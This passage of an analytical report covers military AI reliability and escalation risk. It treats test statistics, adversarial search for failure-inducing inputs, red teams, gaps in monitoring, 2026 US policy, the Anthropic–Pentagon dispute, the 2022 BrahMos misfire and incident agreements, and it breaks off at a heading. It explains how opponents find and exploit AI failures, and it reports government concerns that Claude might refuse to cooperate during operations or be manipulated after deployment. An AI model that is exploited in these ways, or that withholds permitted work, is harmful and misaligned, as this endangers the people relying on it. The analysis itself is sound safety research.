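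Most of those failures would not involve a state outside the war. If only one failure in 100 did, 300 clean trials would support a rate below 1 in 10,000 for the failures that matter most for escalation. But that one-in-100 share would need its own evidence, and it could change quickly if the fighting moved towards a border. The directive allows a stricter standard in such cases because it ties the required testing to the potential consequences of an unintended engagement. Reviewers could ask for far more evidence about a weapon meant for use near a nuclear power's forces than about one meant for a remote battlefield.

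With one failure in n trials, the upper bound rises to about 4.7/n, so testers need about 475 trials instead of 300 to support a failure rate below 1 per cent. If engineers correct the fault instead, they can keep counting the earlier trials only if they show that the correction changed nothing else. That may be possible for a loose cable, but retraining a neural network can alter its response to many inputs. If a weapon's makers retrain it every month and its testers manage ten trials a day, each version might get no more than about 300 trials.

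Engineers know more about a conventional weapon than they learn from testing it. They understand the physics of a fuse and can examine each part separately, so a few live shots may be enough to confirm what they already have good reason to expect. This approach works less well for a neural network, because its makers cannot read its decision rules. Simulation can supply 30,000 trials overnight, but the resulting bound applies to the simulated battlefield, and testers still have to establish how closely that resembles the real one.

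### When the battlefield differs from the test range

The formula assumes that the trials are independent and that the weapon will meet the same mix of conditions in use as in the tests.

Testers can easily overestimate how many of their trials are independent. Suppose they run 300 trials over ten days, and whether the weapon succeeds depends entirely on that day's light and weather. All 30 trials on a given day have the same result, so the testers have only ten independent observations. If all ten are successes, the upper bound on the failure rate is 26 per cent instead of 1 per cent. Real trials usually fall between these extremes, and testers can get closer to 300 independent trials by varying the place, the season and the targets.

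Distribution shift can undermine even a test with independent trials. Suppose a drone never fails in ordinary conditions but fails half the time when civilian vehicles mix with military ones. If such traffic makes up 1 per cent of the test conditions, the overall failure rate is 0.5 per cent, and the drone has a 22 per cent chance of completing 300 trials without a failure. The testers would then correctly report a failure rate below 1 per cent. If refugees fill the roads in a crisis and mixed traffic rises to 20 per cent of conditions, the failure rate becomes 10 per cent, ten times the reported bound, even though the drone and its software are unchanged.

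More trials under the old conditions would not have corrected the estimate. The testers would have had to test mixed traffic separately and report its failure rate, so that commanders would know to keep the drone away from crowded roads. Reporting results by condition also makes the limits on time and area more useful, because a commander can choose an area that resembles the places where the weapon performed well. It cannot help with conditions that nobody thought to test.

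### An opponent who searches for failures

The rule of three also shows how many inputs an opponent must try to find a failure. If software fails on one input in 10,000, an opponent who tries 30,000 inputs at random has a 95 per cent chance of finding one that makes it fail. An opponent with a captured copy of the software could try that many in a little over eight hours, at one a second.

The defence ministry can run the same 30,000 inputs, fix any failures it finds and test again. But an opponent that then tries 300,000 random inputs has a 95 per cent chance of finding a failure even if only one input in 100,000 still causes one. The opponent should need fewer attempts if it starts from inputs that almost cause a failure and adjusts them. Once it finds a trick it can repeat, the average failure rate from testing is a poor guide to the failure rate in battle.

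Capturing a copy is hard, and a pattern that works in software may fail outdoors, as the experiments with printed patches showed. These obstacles make an attack less likely to succeed, but randomly chosen trials do not measure them, even when the system passes every one.

### What red teams and monitoring add

A red team searches for failures instead of sampling typical conditions, so the 3/n formula does not apply to its results. If the team defeats the weapon, it has proved that a weakness exists, and engineers can correct it. If it fails, the strength of the evidence depends on the team's skill, time and access to the software. Six months of failed attempts by five specialists with a copy of the model are good evidence that the weapon is hard to defeat, while one afternoon of failed attempts by two people is weak evidence.

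Two teams that test a system separately can roughly estimate how many weaknesses they have both missed. Suppose the first team finds 12 weaknesses and the second finds 10, including four of the first team's 12, or a third. If the second team also found about a third of all the weaknesses, there are about 30 in total. The teams have found 18 between them, so about 12 are left. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in much the same way. The estimate is probably too low, because both teams are likely to find the easy weaknesses, and an enemy may look for others.

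Monitoring weapons in use adds evidence from real operating conditions, which no test range can fully reproduce. If 3,000 attacks bring no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate falls to 1 in 1,000 for attacks like those. But this bound assumes that every failure is noticed. If investigators discover only half of all unintended engagements, the bound doubles to 6/n, and if they discover one in ten, it rises to 30/n, or 1 in 100. Investigators may have little evidence to work with when a drone destroys itself on impact and sends back no pictures.

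Monitoring can also warn of trouble before a weapon fails. Software can compare the scenes the weapon encounters with those in its tests, and commanders can withdraw it when the two begin to differ. This would have helped with the refugees on the roads. Monitoring is less useful for weapons that a state keeps for a major war, because they produce almost no data until the war begins.

### American policy during 2026

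Two lines of policy developed during 2026. One strengthened the language on reliability, and the other sped up approval and fielding.

Because Directive 3000.09 is department policy and not a statute, the Barrier Removal Board that Hegseth created in January could in theory waive even the directive's testing rules, which the directive's own waiver clause does not allow to be waived. It is unclear whether the board has done so. Separate legislation requires operational testing of major weapons programmes, but many cheap drone programmes are too small to qualify.

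April's revised targeting doctrine says the speed of future warfare "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems", according to a Bloomberg report that NDTV carried. It also calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines" on decisions made with AI but does not supply them. One passage says AI is expected to compare data from several platforms to check whether information is true. This could catch an error like the outdated record behind the Minab school strike, unless the platforms all rely on the same database. The Pentagon told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop "for critical operational decisions", but that phrase does not specify which decisions are critical.

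President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 on 5 June. *Trump Issues AI National Security Directive* (Edwards, 2026) reports that one of the memorandum's four pillars is "assurance", which means making AI reliable, robust, steerable and controllable and protecting it from unauthorised interference. This definition restores the word "robust", which the department had left out of its 2020 principle. A summary by the technology vendor Carahsoft adds that testing must be rigorous throughout, and that no vendor or adversary may disable, degrade or modify a fielded system without the government's knowledge and approval. The memorandum also calls for a roadmap that includes an AI test range.

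The rule on vendors helps governability by keeping control of the off switch with the armed forces and closing one route for sabotage. But a company that discovered a dangerous fault in a fielded model would need approval before disabling or repairing it. During a crisis, that delay could matter if officials did not understand the fault or badly needed the system.

The memorandum also gave the defense secretary 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09 and required annual reviews after that. In June, the law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) warned that the revision could radically change the American approach to AI in warfare. The update was still pending in late July, when *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) described continuing disagreement over what an autonomous weapon is. By late November the department did not appear to have published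 a new version. Until it does, nobody outside the government can tell whether the directive will keep the requirement to test against adaptive adversaries.

In September Hegseth signed a memo to speed up the approval of counter-drone weapons. It tells commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using a weapon, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. Soldiers without a defence against drones can die while officials wait for more data, which is a good argument for considering both risks. The memo also requires approvers to accept existing test results from other parts of the government for commanders who face the same threat. This saves time, but the same drone threat can occur in a desert and beside a busy civilian airport, and good test results in one place are weak evidence about the other. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues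 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, reported that a new version of the guidance followed in November.

Fewer people now check the tests. Directive 3000.09 makes the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, whose office is independent of the programmes that buy weapons, responsible for setting test standards and judging whether autonomous weapons under its oversight meet them. In a May 2025 memo, Hegseth ordered the office cut to 30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior leader, about half its previous staff. The armed services run most of the tests themselves, so the cut mainly affects independent scrutiny. The National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* reports that a Senate proposal would give a new robotics command its own authority over operational tests. That would reduce independent scrutiny further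 because the command, though it would know its weapons well, would be judging weapons it wanted to use.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic, which makes Claude, signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. Negotiations over how the department could use Claude then failed. Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic wanted the department to promise not to use Claude in fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance inside the United States, while the department wanted access for all lawful purposes. Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* reports that in February 2026 the company rejected Hegseth's demand to remove the limits. In March he designated the company a supply chain risk, which bars its products from the department's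 contracts.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has argued that AI is not yet reliable enough for "fully autonomous weapons", and the company has also insisted that humans should make the final decision to use force, NDTV reports. Better test results could address the concern about reliability, but the case for human control would apply even to a weapon that never made a mistake.

The Pentagon has mostly argued about access. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, told CNBC on 20 November that Anthropic was a risk because "they don't want to do the things that we need them to do". Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes him as saying that the company's terms rule out battlefield management and weapons development. Those exclusions are much broader than the two limits described in accounts of the negotiations, and the public statements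 do not explain the difference. Michael did not claim that present models are reliable enough to choose targets. The department had told Bloomberg in June that its AI does not select or strike targets autonomously, so by its own account the weapons in dispute were not in use.

In court, the department also raised Claude's reliability, saying it feared that lives could be lost if Claude refused to cooperate during an operation, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). As evidence, it showed that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and that Anthropic had said a potential operation would breach its terms. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that Anthropic later resolved the refusals, and that the government dropped its claim that the company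 could manipulate the model after deployment.

Anthropic is worried about a weapon that attacks when it should not, while the Pentagon is worried about a model that does nothing when it is needed. The directive's definition of failure covers both. Making one less likely can make the other more likely, because a model that refuses whenever it is unsure will also refuse some legitimate requests. A mistaken attack is the more direct risk for accidental escalation, although a missile defence that refused to fire could lead to many deaths and a larger war.

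Neither side appears to have published a failure rate it would accept for a fully autonomous weapon, or test results that would show whether Claude meets one. Directive 3000.09 does not define "fully autonomous". Its category of autonomous weapons includes those that an operator supervises and can stop, and it is unclear whether Anthropic's objection covers all of these. The military used Claude to support operations in the Iran war after the talks had collapsed, according to CNBC. This suggests commanders found it useful, but supporting an operation is a different task from selecting targets without a person.

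The courts have not settled whether Claude is fit for use in weapons. In August a federal judge in California, Rita Lin, struck down one of two designations, finding that the department had acted from "a desire to make a public example" of Anthropic. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other, two to one. It held that the law behind that designation does not require hostile intent and considered only whether Hegseth's conclusion was reasonable, so it did not have to decide the technical question. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports that in October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The government opposed the request on 18 November, according to Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing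 Bid* (2026). Two days later, Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court would probably agree to rehear the case.

The dispute is also about who should decide when a model is reliable enough. The Pentagon's best argument is that its officials are accountable to an elected president and to Congress. They also know what an operation requires, and they cannot plan a war around the separate terms of a dozen suppliers. A developer, however, knows how its model was trained and where it tends to fail, and manufacturers commonly refuse to approve their products for uses they consider unsafe. The developer's refusal matters more when the government's checks are weak, and in late 2026 the department had a smaller test office and an overdue weapons directive.

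A company's refusal is an unreliable safeguard, though. The department can buy from a competitor with fewer restrictions, and Anthropic's limits would have kept Claude out of a weapon without making the weapon any safer. An agreed test would address reliability more directly. The department could publish a maximum failure rate, give the developer and an independent red team access to the trials, and keep a person in control until the results met the standard. At ten trials a day, supporting a claim that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000 would take about eight years, far longer than any current model stays in use.

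## International commitments and agreements on incidents

On 9 March 2022, an Indian missile flew into Pakistan and crashed near the city of Mian Channu. Two days later, India said it had launched the missile by accident. Both countries have nuclear weapons and have fought three wars, but Pakistan did not fire back. National rules like the Pentagon's directive can make such accidents rarer. After an accident, the outcome depends on how a foreign government interprets it, which no state can control alone. Governments have tried to reduce the risk of both accidents and misinterpretation through joint declarations, summits and hotlines.

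### The Indian missile that landed in Pakistan

The missile was a BrahMos, a cruise missile that India developed with Russia, and Pakistani officials said it was unarmed. *India Accidentally Fires Missile Into Pakistan* (Kimball, 2022) reports that the next day a Pakistani military spokesman traced it to the Indian city of Sirsa. He said its path had endangered passenger flights in both countries' airspace.

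India took about 48 hours to confirm that it had launched a missile into Pakistan. Its defence ministry then blamed a technical malfunction during routine maintenance and called the incident "deeply regrettable", according to DW's *India reports 'accidental firing' of missile into Pakistan* (2022). A 2005 agreement requires India and Pakistan to give each other at least 72 hours' notice of ballistic missile tests, but it could hardly apply to the unintended launch of a cruise missile.

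The official explanation later changed. In August, Kadidal (2022) reported that an Indian inquiry had blamed three air force officers for departing from standard procedures, and that the air force had dismissed them. According to The Defence Space's *IAF reveals reasons behind accidental BrahMos combat missile firing into Pakistan*, the air force said in a later court filing that the missile's combat connectors had remained attached to a junction box before a road convoy was due to move. Nothing in these accounts suggests that AI played a part.

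Kimball notes that restraint was easier because the missile carried no nuclear warhead, hit no military target and killed nobody, and because relations between the two countries were fairly calm. India gave no public explanation in the first two days, so its explanation cannot be the reason for Pakistan's restraint during that time. A single unarmed missile makes little sense as the start of a war, so the launch looked like a mistake. Tolerating it also did Pakistan little harm, and the public record does not show which of these two factors mattered more to Pakistan's leaders.

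If the 2022 misfire had happened during the fighting of May 2025, when India was firing BrahMos missiles at Pakistan on purpose, it would have looked like one more attack. The Wire's *Misfired BrahMos Which Landed in Pakistan Could Have Led to Warlike Situation* reports that India's government has said the misfire could have led to a warlike situation. The government said this in court while defending the dismissal of one of the officers involved, so it had a reason to stress how serious the error was.

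Some Pakistani analysts still do not believe India's claim that it fired the BrahMos missile into Pakistan by accident. Kazmi rules out an accidental launch and considers a deliberate one most likely. Hassan (2024), in *Real motives behind BrahMos firing into Pakistan*, lists the Indian inquiry's findings and doubts them. India investigated itself, and changing its explanation from a technical malfunction to human error probably did not help its credibility. These doubts had little effect in a calm period, but in a crisis a government that shared them might have retaliated, because whether an accident escalates depends partly on whether the other side believes it was an accident.

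### What the Political Declaration asks for

The broadest set of international commitments on reliable military AI is the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, which the United States drafted and presented at a summit in The Hague in February 2023. The two-page declaration is not legally binding.

The declaration closely follows the 2020 American principles on defined uses, testing throughout a system's life, and safeguards such as the ability to detect unintended behaviour and switch the system off. Neither mentions robustness or deliberate deception by an enemy. The declaration adds that if a system keeps learning after it enters service, states should check that its critical safety features have not degraded.

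Steene and Jenks (2023) explain in *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* that the declaration covers decision-support systems and intelligence software as well as weapons. Steene, a Pentagon official, helped develop the declaration. A chatbot like the one behind the false report about the Chinese ship therefore falls under the declaration, although it falls outside the Pentagon's weapons directive. The declaration also calls for training to reduce automation bias.

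Steene and Jenks write that testing and safeguards should be stricter where a failure would have worse consequences. On that reading, software that could cause a clash with a nuclear power needs the strictest tests. However, the declaration sets no failure rate and does not mention escalation. As an example of a safeguard, Steene and Jenks describe automatic systems that monitor a space rocket's flight and destroy the rocket if it goes wrong. A similar device might have destroyed the BrahMos before it crossed the border, but armed forces have reason to be wary of fitting one to a combat missile, because an enemy might find a way to trigger it.

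If every state followed the declaration, there would probably be fewer accidents. But the declaration has no provision for warning neighbours when a system fails or for explaining an accident afterwards. It does not cover the last two links in the chain from input to response, in which the other side interprets the act and responds.

### Endorsements, summits and UN talks

Thirty-two states had endorsed the declaration by 1 November 2023. Vergun's *U.S. Endorses Responsible AI Measures for Global Militaries* reports that the State Department later counted 47. China, Russia, India and Pakistan were not among them. Most pairs of rivals whose accidents could lead to nuclear war therefore include at least one state that has not accepted even these general commitments.

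The United States does not appear to have withdrawn its endorsement, but the Pentagon's new power to waive testing rules and its 30-day target for fielding commercial models fit the declaration poorly.

The summit in The Hague, the first in a series called REAIM (Responsible AI in the Military Domain), produced a general call to action that both the United States and China supported. About 60 states backed a more detailed "blueprint for action" at the second summit, in Seoul in September 2024, but China did not. At the third, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed the final document, and neither the United States nor China did. The texts have become more specific while support from the strongest military powers has fallen.

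The UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI in the military domain in December 2024. It is not binding, and its main practical effect was to collect governments' views. Separate talks on autonomous weapons take place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as blinding lasers. The negotiators decide by consensus, so one state can block a result. They had until the treaty's review conference in November 2026 to propose the elements of an agreement. No treaty specifically on autonomous weapons was in force at the end of that month.

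A newer initiative covers the most advanced AI models in general. The Tribune's *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly* reports that 22 political leaders signed a call in September 2026 for governments to report serious incidents to one another. The leaders also want the UN to consider a body, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, that could verify compliance. The United States and China did not sign.

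None of the existing commitments provides for verification. States that endorse the Political Declaration promise to release "appropriate information" about how they carry it out, and they decide what is appropriate. Steene and Jenks say the declaration's auditing clause concerns a state's own defence personnel and gives outsiders no right to inspect.

Inspection would be hard even if states allowed it. Fujimoto and Benz compare AI with the Soviet SS-20 and SS-25 missiles, which looked identical from outside, although a 1987 treaty banned only the SS-20. Inspectors could tell them apart by measuring neutrons from their warheads. No comparable measurement can yet show that a neural network will behave safely.

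Unverified promises still have some use. CNAS's *AI and International Stability* (2021), by Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre, argues that officials who want more testing can cite a public commitment in disputes inside their own ministry. It adds that a promise that clearly contradicts a state's conduct can weaken both the state's credibility and the norm. A government also benefits from testing its own weapons even if its rivals do not test theirs, since it does not want its weapons to hit the wrong target.

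### How three proposals would work in a collision at sea

Horowitz and Scharre examine specific confidence-building measures without endorsing any of them. These include shared testing standards, markings on autonomous vehicles, and an agreement on incidents between such vehicles. A hypothetical collision shows how each of these three might work.

Arland and Belmark both claim a shallow bay at the mouth of their border river. At two in the morning, an uncrewed Arland patrol boat rams and sinks an uncrewed Belmark boat that is mapping the seabed. Arland's steering software had misclassified the radar echo from the low Belmark boat as a wave. Belmark's navy knows only that its boat went silent while an Arland boat was next to it. A Belmark frigate is 40 minutes away.

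A shared testing standard could have prevented the collision if it had required trials with small boats in rough water at night. It could also help Belmark judge afterwards whether the collision was an accident. Suppose the standard allows one failure to avoid another boat in 10,000 encounters, and Arland's patrol boats meet other craft 200 times a night. Belmark should then expect a collision about every 50 nights, which makes an accident a plausible explanation.

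Better software would make the collision less likely, but it would also make Arland's claim of an accident less convincing. If Arland's boats failed only once in ten million encounters, an accidental collision would happen about once in 137 years. After a collision, Belmark would have more reason to suspect that Arland sank the boat on purpose, or that a third party had interfered with the software. The improvement is still worth having because it prevents nearly all the collisions, but states with very reliable systems need other ways to show that a rare collision was accidental.

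Painted signs, lights or a radio signal could mark a vehicle as autonomous. Horowitz and Scharre compare such markings to a fighter pilot's tipping a wing to show the missiles underneath. If Arland's boat had broadcast such a signal, Belmark's boat could have kept further away. After the collision, Belmark would have known that no Arland sailor had been at the wheel, although somebody could still have programmed the boat to ram.

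A marking is useful only if it is accurate and easy to understand. Arland could falsely put an autonomy light on a boat that an officer was steering by remote control. Many vehicles switch between remote and autonomous control, and the signal would have to change each time. Operators have sometimes misunderstood what their own automated systems were doing, so foreign observers are likely to do worse. Horowitz and Scharre warn that a signal that others trust but misread could be at least as dangerous as no signal.

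The incidents agreement seems the most promising of the three. It would build on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union, which restricted dangerous manoeuvres and harassment by their ships, set up ways to communicate about naval movements and arranged regular consultations. A version for autonomous vehicles could require Arland and Belmark to keep their boats 500 metres apart, announce patrols in the disputed bay a day ahead and connect their naval headquarters by telephone.

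With these rules, Arland's boat would have had to turn away long before the collision. If it failed to, Belmark would see on its own radar that the boat had broken a rule. Arland's duty officer could call within minutes, stop the other patrol boats and ask Belmark to hold back its frigate. At the next consultation, engineers could discuss how to prevent a repeat. The rules concern what a boat visibly does, so Belmark would not need to read Arland's software for any of this, which avoids much of the verification problem.

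States could also agree that their autonomous vehicles will fire only if they are fired on first. If both sides kept to that rule, two properly working machines could not start an exchange of fire. States would need to specify whether ramming counts as an attack, because otherwise an autonomous boat might shoot in response to an accidental collision.

The record of such agreements is mixed. The 1972 US-Soviet agreement on incidents at sea has a good reputation, but American and Chinese ships and aircraft continued to have incidents after their governments signed similar agreements in 1998 and 2014. India and China clashed on their border in 2020 despite several agreements, though both sides generally avoided using firearms, as the agreements required, which probably saved lives. States also abandon rules that put them at too great a disadvantage. In the First World War, submarines could not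 follow the old rules on stopping merchant ships without surfacing and exposing themselves to attack, so their commanders began sinking ships without restriction. Similarly, a rule requiring autonomous patrol boats to keep their distance has little downside in peacetime but might be a serious disadvantage in war.

Closing the bay to autonomous boats would have prevented the collision. But both governments may be unwilling to agree to that, because withdrawing their boats could look like giving up their claims.

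### When "it was an accident" may be a lie

A state that attacks on purpose can call the attack an accident to avoid retaliation. If Belmark's leaders know this, Arland's apology may do little to persuade them that its attack was an accident. Bayes' theorem shows how little the apology should persuade them, and what evidence should persuade them more.

Suppose Arland would always call the collision an accident if it was one, and would do so 80 per cent of the time if it was a deliberate attack. The claim is then only 1.25 times as likely after an accident as after an attack. Suppose also that Arland would hand over the boat's complete recordings within a day after 90 per cent of accidents, but after only 10 per cent of attacks, because the recordings would show that the collision was deliberate. Handing them over within a day is then nine times as likely after an accident as after an attack.

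| What Belmark knows | Chance of an accident in a calm period | Chance of an accident in a crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Only the collision | 50% | 10% |
| Arland says it was an accident | 56% | 12% |
| Arland also hands over its recordings | 92% | 56% |

Arland's claim hardly changes Belmark's view unless it comes with the recordings, which change it a great deal but still leave the question almost open in a crisis. If Arland makes the claim in a calm period but refuses to hand over the recordings, Belmark's estimate falls from 56 to 12 per cent. A government that stays silent for two days while it investigates may therefore look guilty even if it is honest.

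Arland could forge the recordings, but Belmark can compare them with its own radar data, and a forgery that fails the comparison would be strong evidence of an attack. Arland could also offer evidence that an attacker would have reason to withhold, by stopping its patrols, paying for the boat and letting Belmark's engineers examine the wreck. If a state claims one accident after another, each claim will convince fewer people.

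Arland's claim that the collision was an accident can reduce the danger even if Belmark does not believe it. By making the claim, Arland gives up openly using the collision as a threat, and Belmark's leaders can publicly accept the explanation if they want a reason not to retaliate. The risk is that Arland learns it can attack and avoid retaliation by apologising. Belmark can limit that risk by making its restraint depend on evidence and compensation.

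### What test results can give away

Belmark would be more likely to believe the incident was an accident if Arland had published its test results. But military staffs have good reason to keep such results secret. An enemy who read that the software often misses low boats in rough water would know which boats to use for an attack, and when.

Horowitz and Scharre reply that a state can describe how it tests without publishing the results. The United States already does something similar with legal reviews of new weapons, encouraging other states to carry them out while keeping its own confidential. Arland could say that it tests its boats at night, in storms and against small craft, and that officials outside the programme must approve the results. This would give away little, but Belmark could not tell whether the tests took place or what they found.

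Sharing good methods may also help a rival build more effective weapons. Horowitz and Scharre say that governments would have to weigh this risk against the danger from a rival's accident-prone weapons, but do not say which is greater. That probably depends on the function being improved. Arland gains if Belmark's boats are better at avoiding collisions, staying out of forbidden areas and obeying an order to stop, but not if Belmark's missiles are better at finding Arland's ships. The two navies could therefore share test methods for navigation and shutdown while keeping everything about target recognition secret.

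After an accident, a state may have to reveal more than it would like. If the accident involved one of its boats, for example, the state could hand over the boat's track and last commands but withhold the raw radar data, which would show how well its sensors work. If states agreed in advance on which records each would provide, the handover would be faster and a refusal would be more informative.

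### The US-China incident channel

The United States and China have taken a first step towards a hotline for AI accidents. On 25 September 2026, after Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, the White House announced a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents involving super intelligence, its term for AI. China's State Council confirmed the plan the next day in almost the same words, but used the term "AI". *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both statements. The two governments also set up a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next exchange due in November.

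In a November speech, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States and China would be able to warn each other promptly about serious incidents, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by Russian state media. He also expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. The alert channel was still under development on 12 November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026).

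President Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent said they had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Trump told reporters that the two countries would set up "joint guardrails" on AI but gave no details (KJZZ, *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results*, 2026).

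The evidence for the military agreement is thin. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that the agreement appeared in no written statement after the talks. China's foreign ministry said that the two countries should keep AI under human control but did not mention limits on military systems, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. The Czech article also raises the question of whether a human would have to approve each strike or only the operation as a whole. Udinmwen (2026) writes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the agreement will work.

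Bessent's version extends the two countries' 2024 statement on nuclear weapons to a much wider range of operations. But it would not have prevented the errors that came closest to causing a clash, because people ordered the boarding of the Chinese ship and a Patriot crew chose to fire at the Tornado. It also would not cover a collision between two uncrewed boats, which would not be a "major military operation."

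The incident channel could be more useful, but neither government has said which incidents it covers. The Tribune argues that the 1963 hotline between Washington and Moscow worked because both sides knew what a nuclear incident looked like, and that AI incidents have no shared definition. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo of the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge suggests that an AI agent breaking into websites in either country would be a likely reason to use the channel. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two sides to concentrate on incidents that do grave physical or financial damage, such as an AI system mistakenly attacking a hospital's computers and forcing it to close. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, says that both leaders should quickly learn of an incident affecting nuclear command. None of them describes a drone that crosses a border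 or fires by mistake.

Governments can also report only the incidents they know about. *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*, an article in the Slovenian newspaper Delo, says that no US federal law requires AI companies to tell the government about safety incidents. Armed forces will probably learn of their own accidents sooner, but they may not recognise AI as the cause. If American officers had boarded the Chinese ship, they would have believed their intelligence was sound. The US government could not have reported an AI incident until somebody traced the claim to the chatbot.

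Defining an incident by its effects would avoid this difficulty. Each side could promise to call the other whenever one of its weapons or uncrewed vehicles unintentionally crosses a border, fires or causes a collision, even if nobody yet knows the cause. That rule would have required India to call Pakistan within minutes in 2022. After a boarding based on false intelligence, the call could come only once someone found the error, so the ship would still have needed a check before the aircraft took off.

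## What the cases share and whether reliability lowers the risk

An incident channel can limit the damage after an accident. Reliable and manipulation-resistant AI is supposed to prevent the accident, but the seven cases only partly support that expectation, because the errors had different origins and different things stopped them.

### The seven cases compared

| Case | Source of error | What stopped it or could stop it | Closeness to force against another state | Requirement that matters most |
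|---|---|---|---|---|
| False report about a Chinese ship, 2026 | A chatbot misidentified the cargo | Officials checked the original data while forces were preparing (fourth link) | Armed personnel were ready to board and aircraft were in the air | Independent confirmation before using force |
| Patriot shootdowns, 2003 | Overly broad criteria for missiles and missing identification signals | Nothing stopped the shots, but the victims' governments had reason to see a mistake (fifth link) | Crews used force, but against friendly aircraft | Reliability in realistic conditions |
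| Soviet missile warning, 1983 | Computers classified reflected sunlight as missiles | The duty officer disbelieved the warning (third link) | No known preparation to launch; experts disagree about the danger | Independent sensors |
| Attacks on target recognition | Patterns designed to deceive software | A second kind of sensor, or a person who looks at the picture (second and third links) | None known; experiments only | Resistance to manipulation |
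| Language models in simulated crises | Forceful or inconsistent advice | Staff officers who reject the advice (third link) | None; simulations only | A written standard for advice, with repeated tests |
| Directive 3000.09 | Any failure of an autonomous weapon, including one that an enemy causes | Tests before fielding and limits during an attack (second and fourth links) | No public case of the directive stopping a weapon | Limits on time and area |
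| International commitments, with the Indian missile of 2022 | Officers departed from procedures | Pakistan did not retaliate (sixth link) | A missile crossed a border and crashed | Rapid notification |

Four of the rows include real events, but there is evidence that AI in the modern sense played a part in only one of them, the ship episode. The cases are therefore better evidence of how an error can spread than of how often AI will cause one.

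Greater reliability would have helped most in 1983 and 2003, when computers misread what their sensors detected. A way to deactivate the weapon might have helped only with the Indian missile, because in the other three events the people in charge either believed the machine or could already overrule it.

The cases also differed in how much time people had. Petrov and the officials in the ship episode had time to look for confirmation, but the crew that shot down the Tornado had almost none. Three events are too few to establish a pattern, but they suggest that a human check is much less useful when the person has almost no time to make it.

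Nobody can calculate from these cases how much reliability reduces the danger, because armed forces keep many near misses secret and an accident that a good system prevents leaves no record. The answer depends partly on how people and governments behave once they have better systems, and four objections concern that behavior.

### More reliable weapons and more frequent use

The expected number of failures is the failure rate multiplied by the number of uses. Suppose Arland's drones carry out 1,000 attacks a year and fail once in every 1,000, so Arland should expect one failure a year. If engineers reduce the failure rate to one in 10,000, and commanders trust the improved drones enough to carry out 20,000 attacks a year, the expected number of failures rises to two. The chance of at least one failure in a year rises from 63 to 86 per cent, even though each attack is a tenth as likely to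 fail.

Use would have to grow more than tenfold to cancel a tenfold improvement in reliability, and growth on that scale is plausible. With the Maven Smart System, 20 people in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps matched the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq that needed more than 2,000 support staff, according to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026). During the war with Iran, the software reportedly brought information to senior commanders in minutes instead of hours or days. It removed a shortage of staff that would once have limited how many targets American forces could attack, though it did not decide the number.

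Whether the extra uses add to the danger depends on whether Arland's forces would have carried out those 19,000 attacks anyway. If they would have, using older weapons that failed once in 1,000 uses, the better drones cut the total number of failures from 20 a year to two. The objection is sound only for attacks that the better drones make possible or attractive.

Some attacks would probably be of that kind. CNAS suggests that AI could make leaders willing to take more risk, because they expect to lose fewer of their own people or believe the weapons are more precise. A cabinet that would not send pilots across the river might send drones. CNAS also says that leaders might instead come to see AI as uniquely dangerous and use it less.

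The risk of escalation depends more on where attacks take place than on how many there are in total. Suppose 100 of Arland's original 1,000 attacks took place near the forces of a state outside the war. Arland could expect 0.1 failures a year there, or one every ten years. If the number of attacks grows to 20,000 and a tenth still take place in that area, the expected number of failures there doubles to 0.2 a year. If Arland instead keeps the number of attacks in that area at 100, the expected number falls to 0.01 a year, or one every hundred years, even though failures elsewhere have become more common.

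This objection narrows the claim. Reliability still makes each use safer, but it makes a war safer only if use grows more slowly than reliability improves. A cap on the most dangerous uses would preserve most of the benefit. Directive 3000.09 comes close to such a cap by limiting the time and area of each attack, but those limits do not restrict how many attacks a commander may order.

### How people check a system they trust

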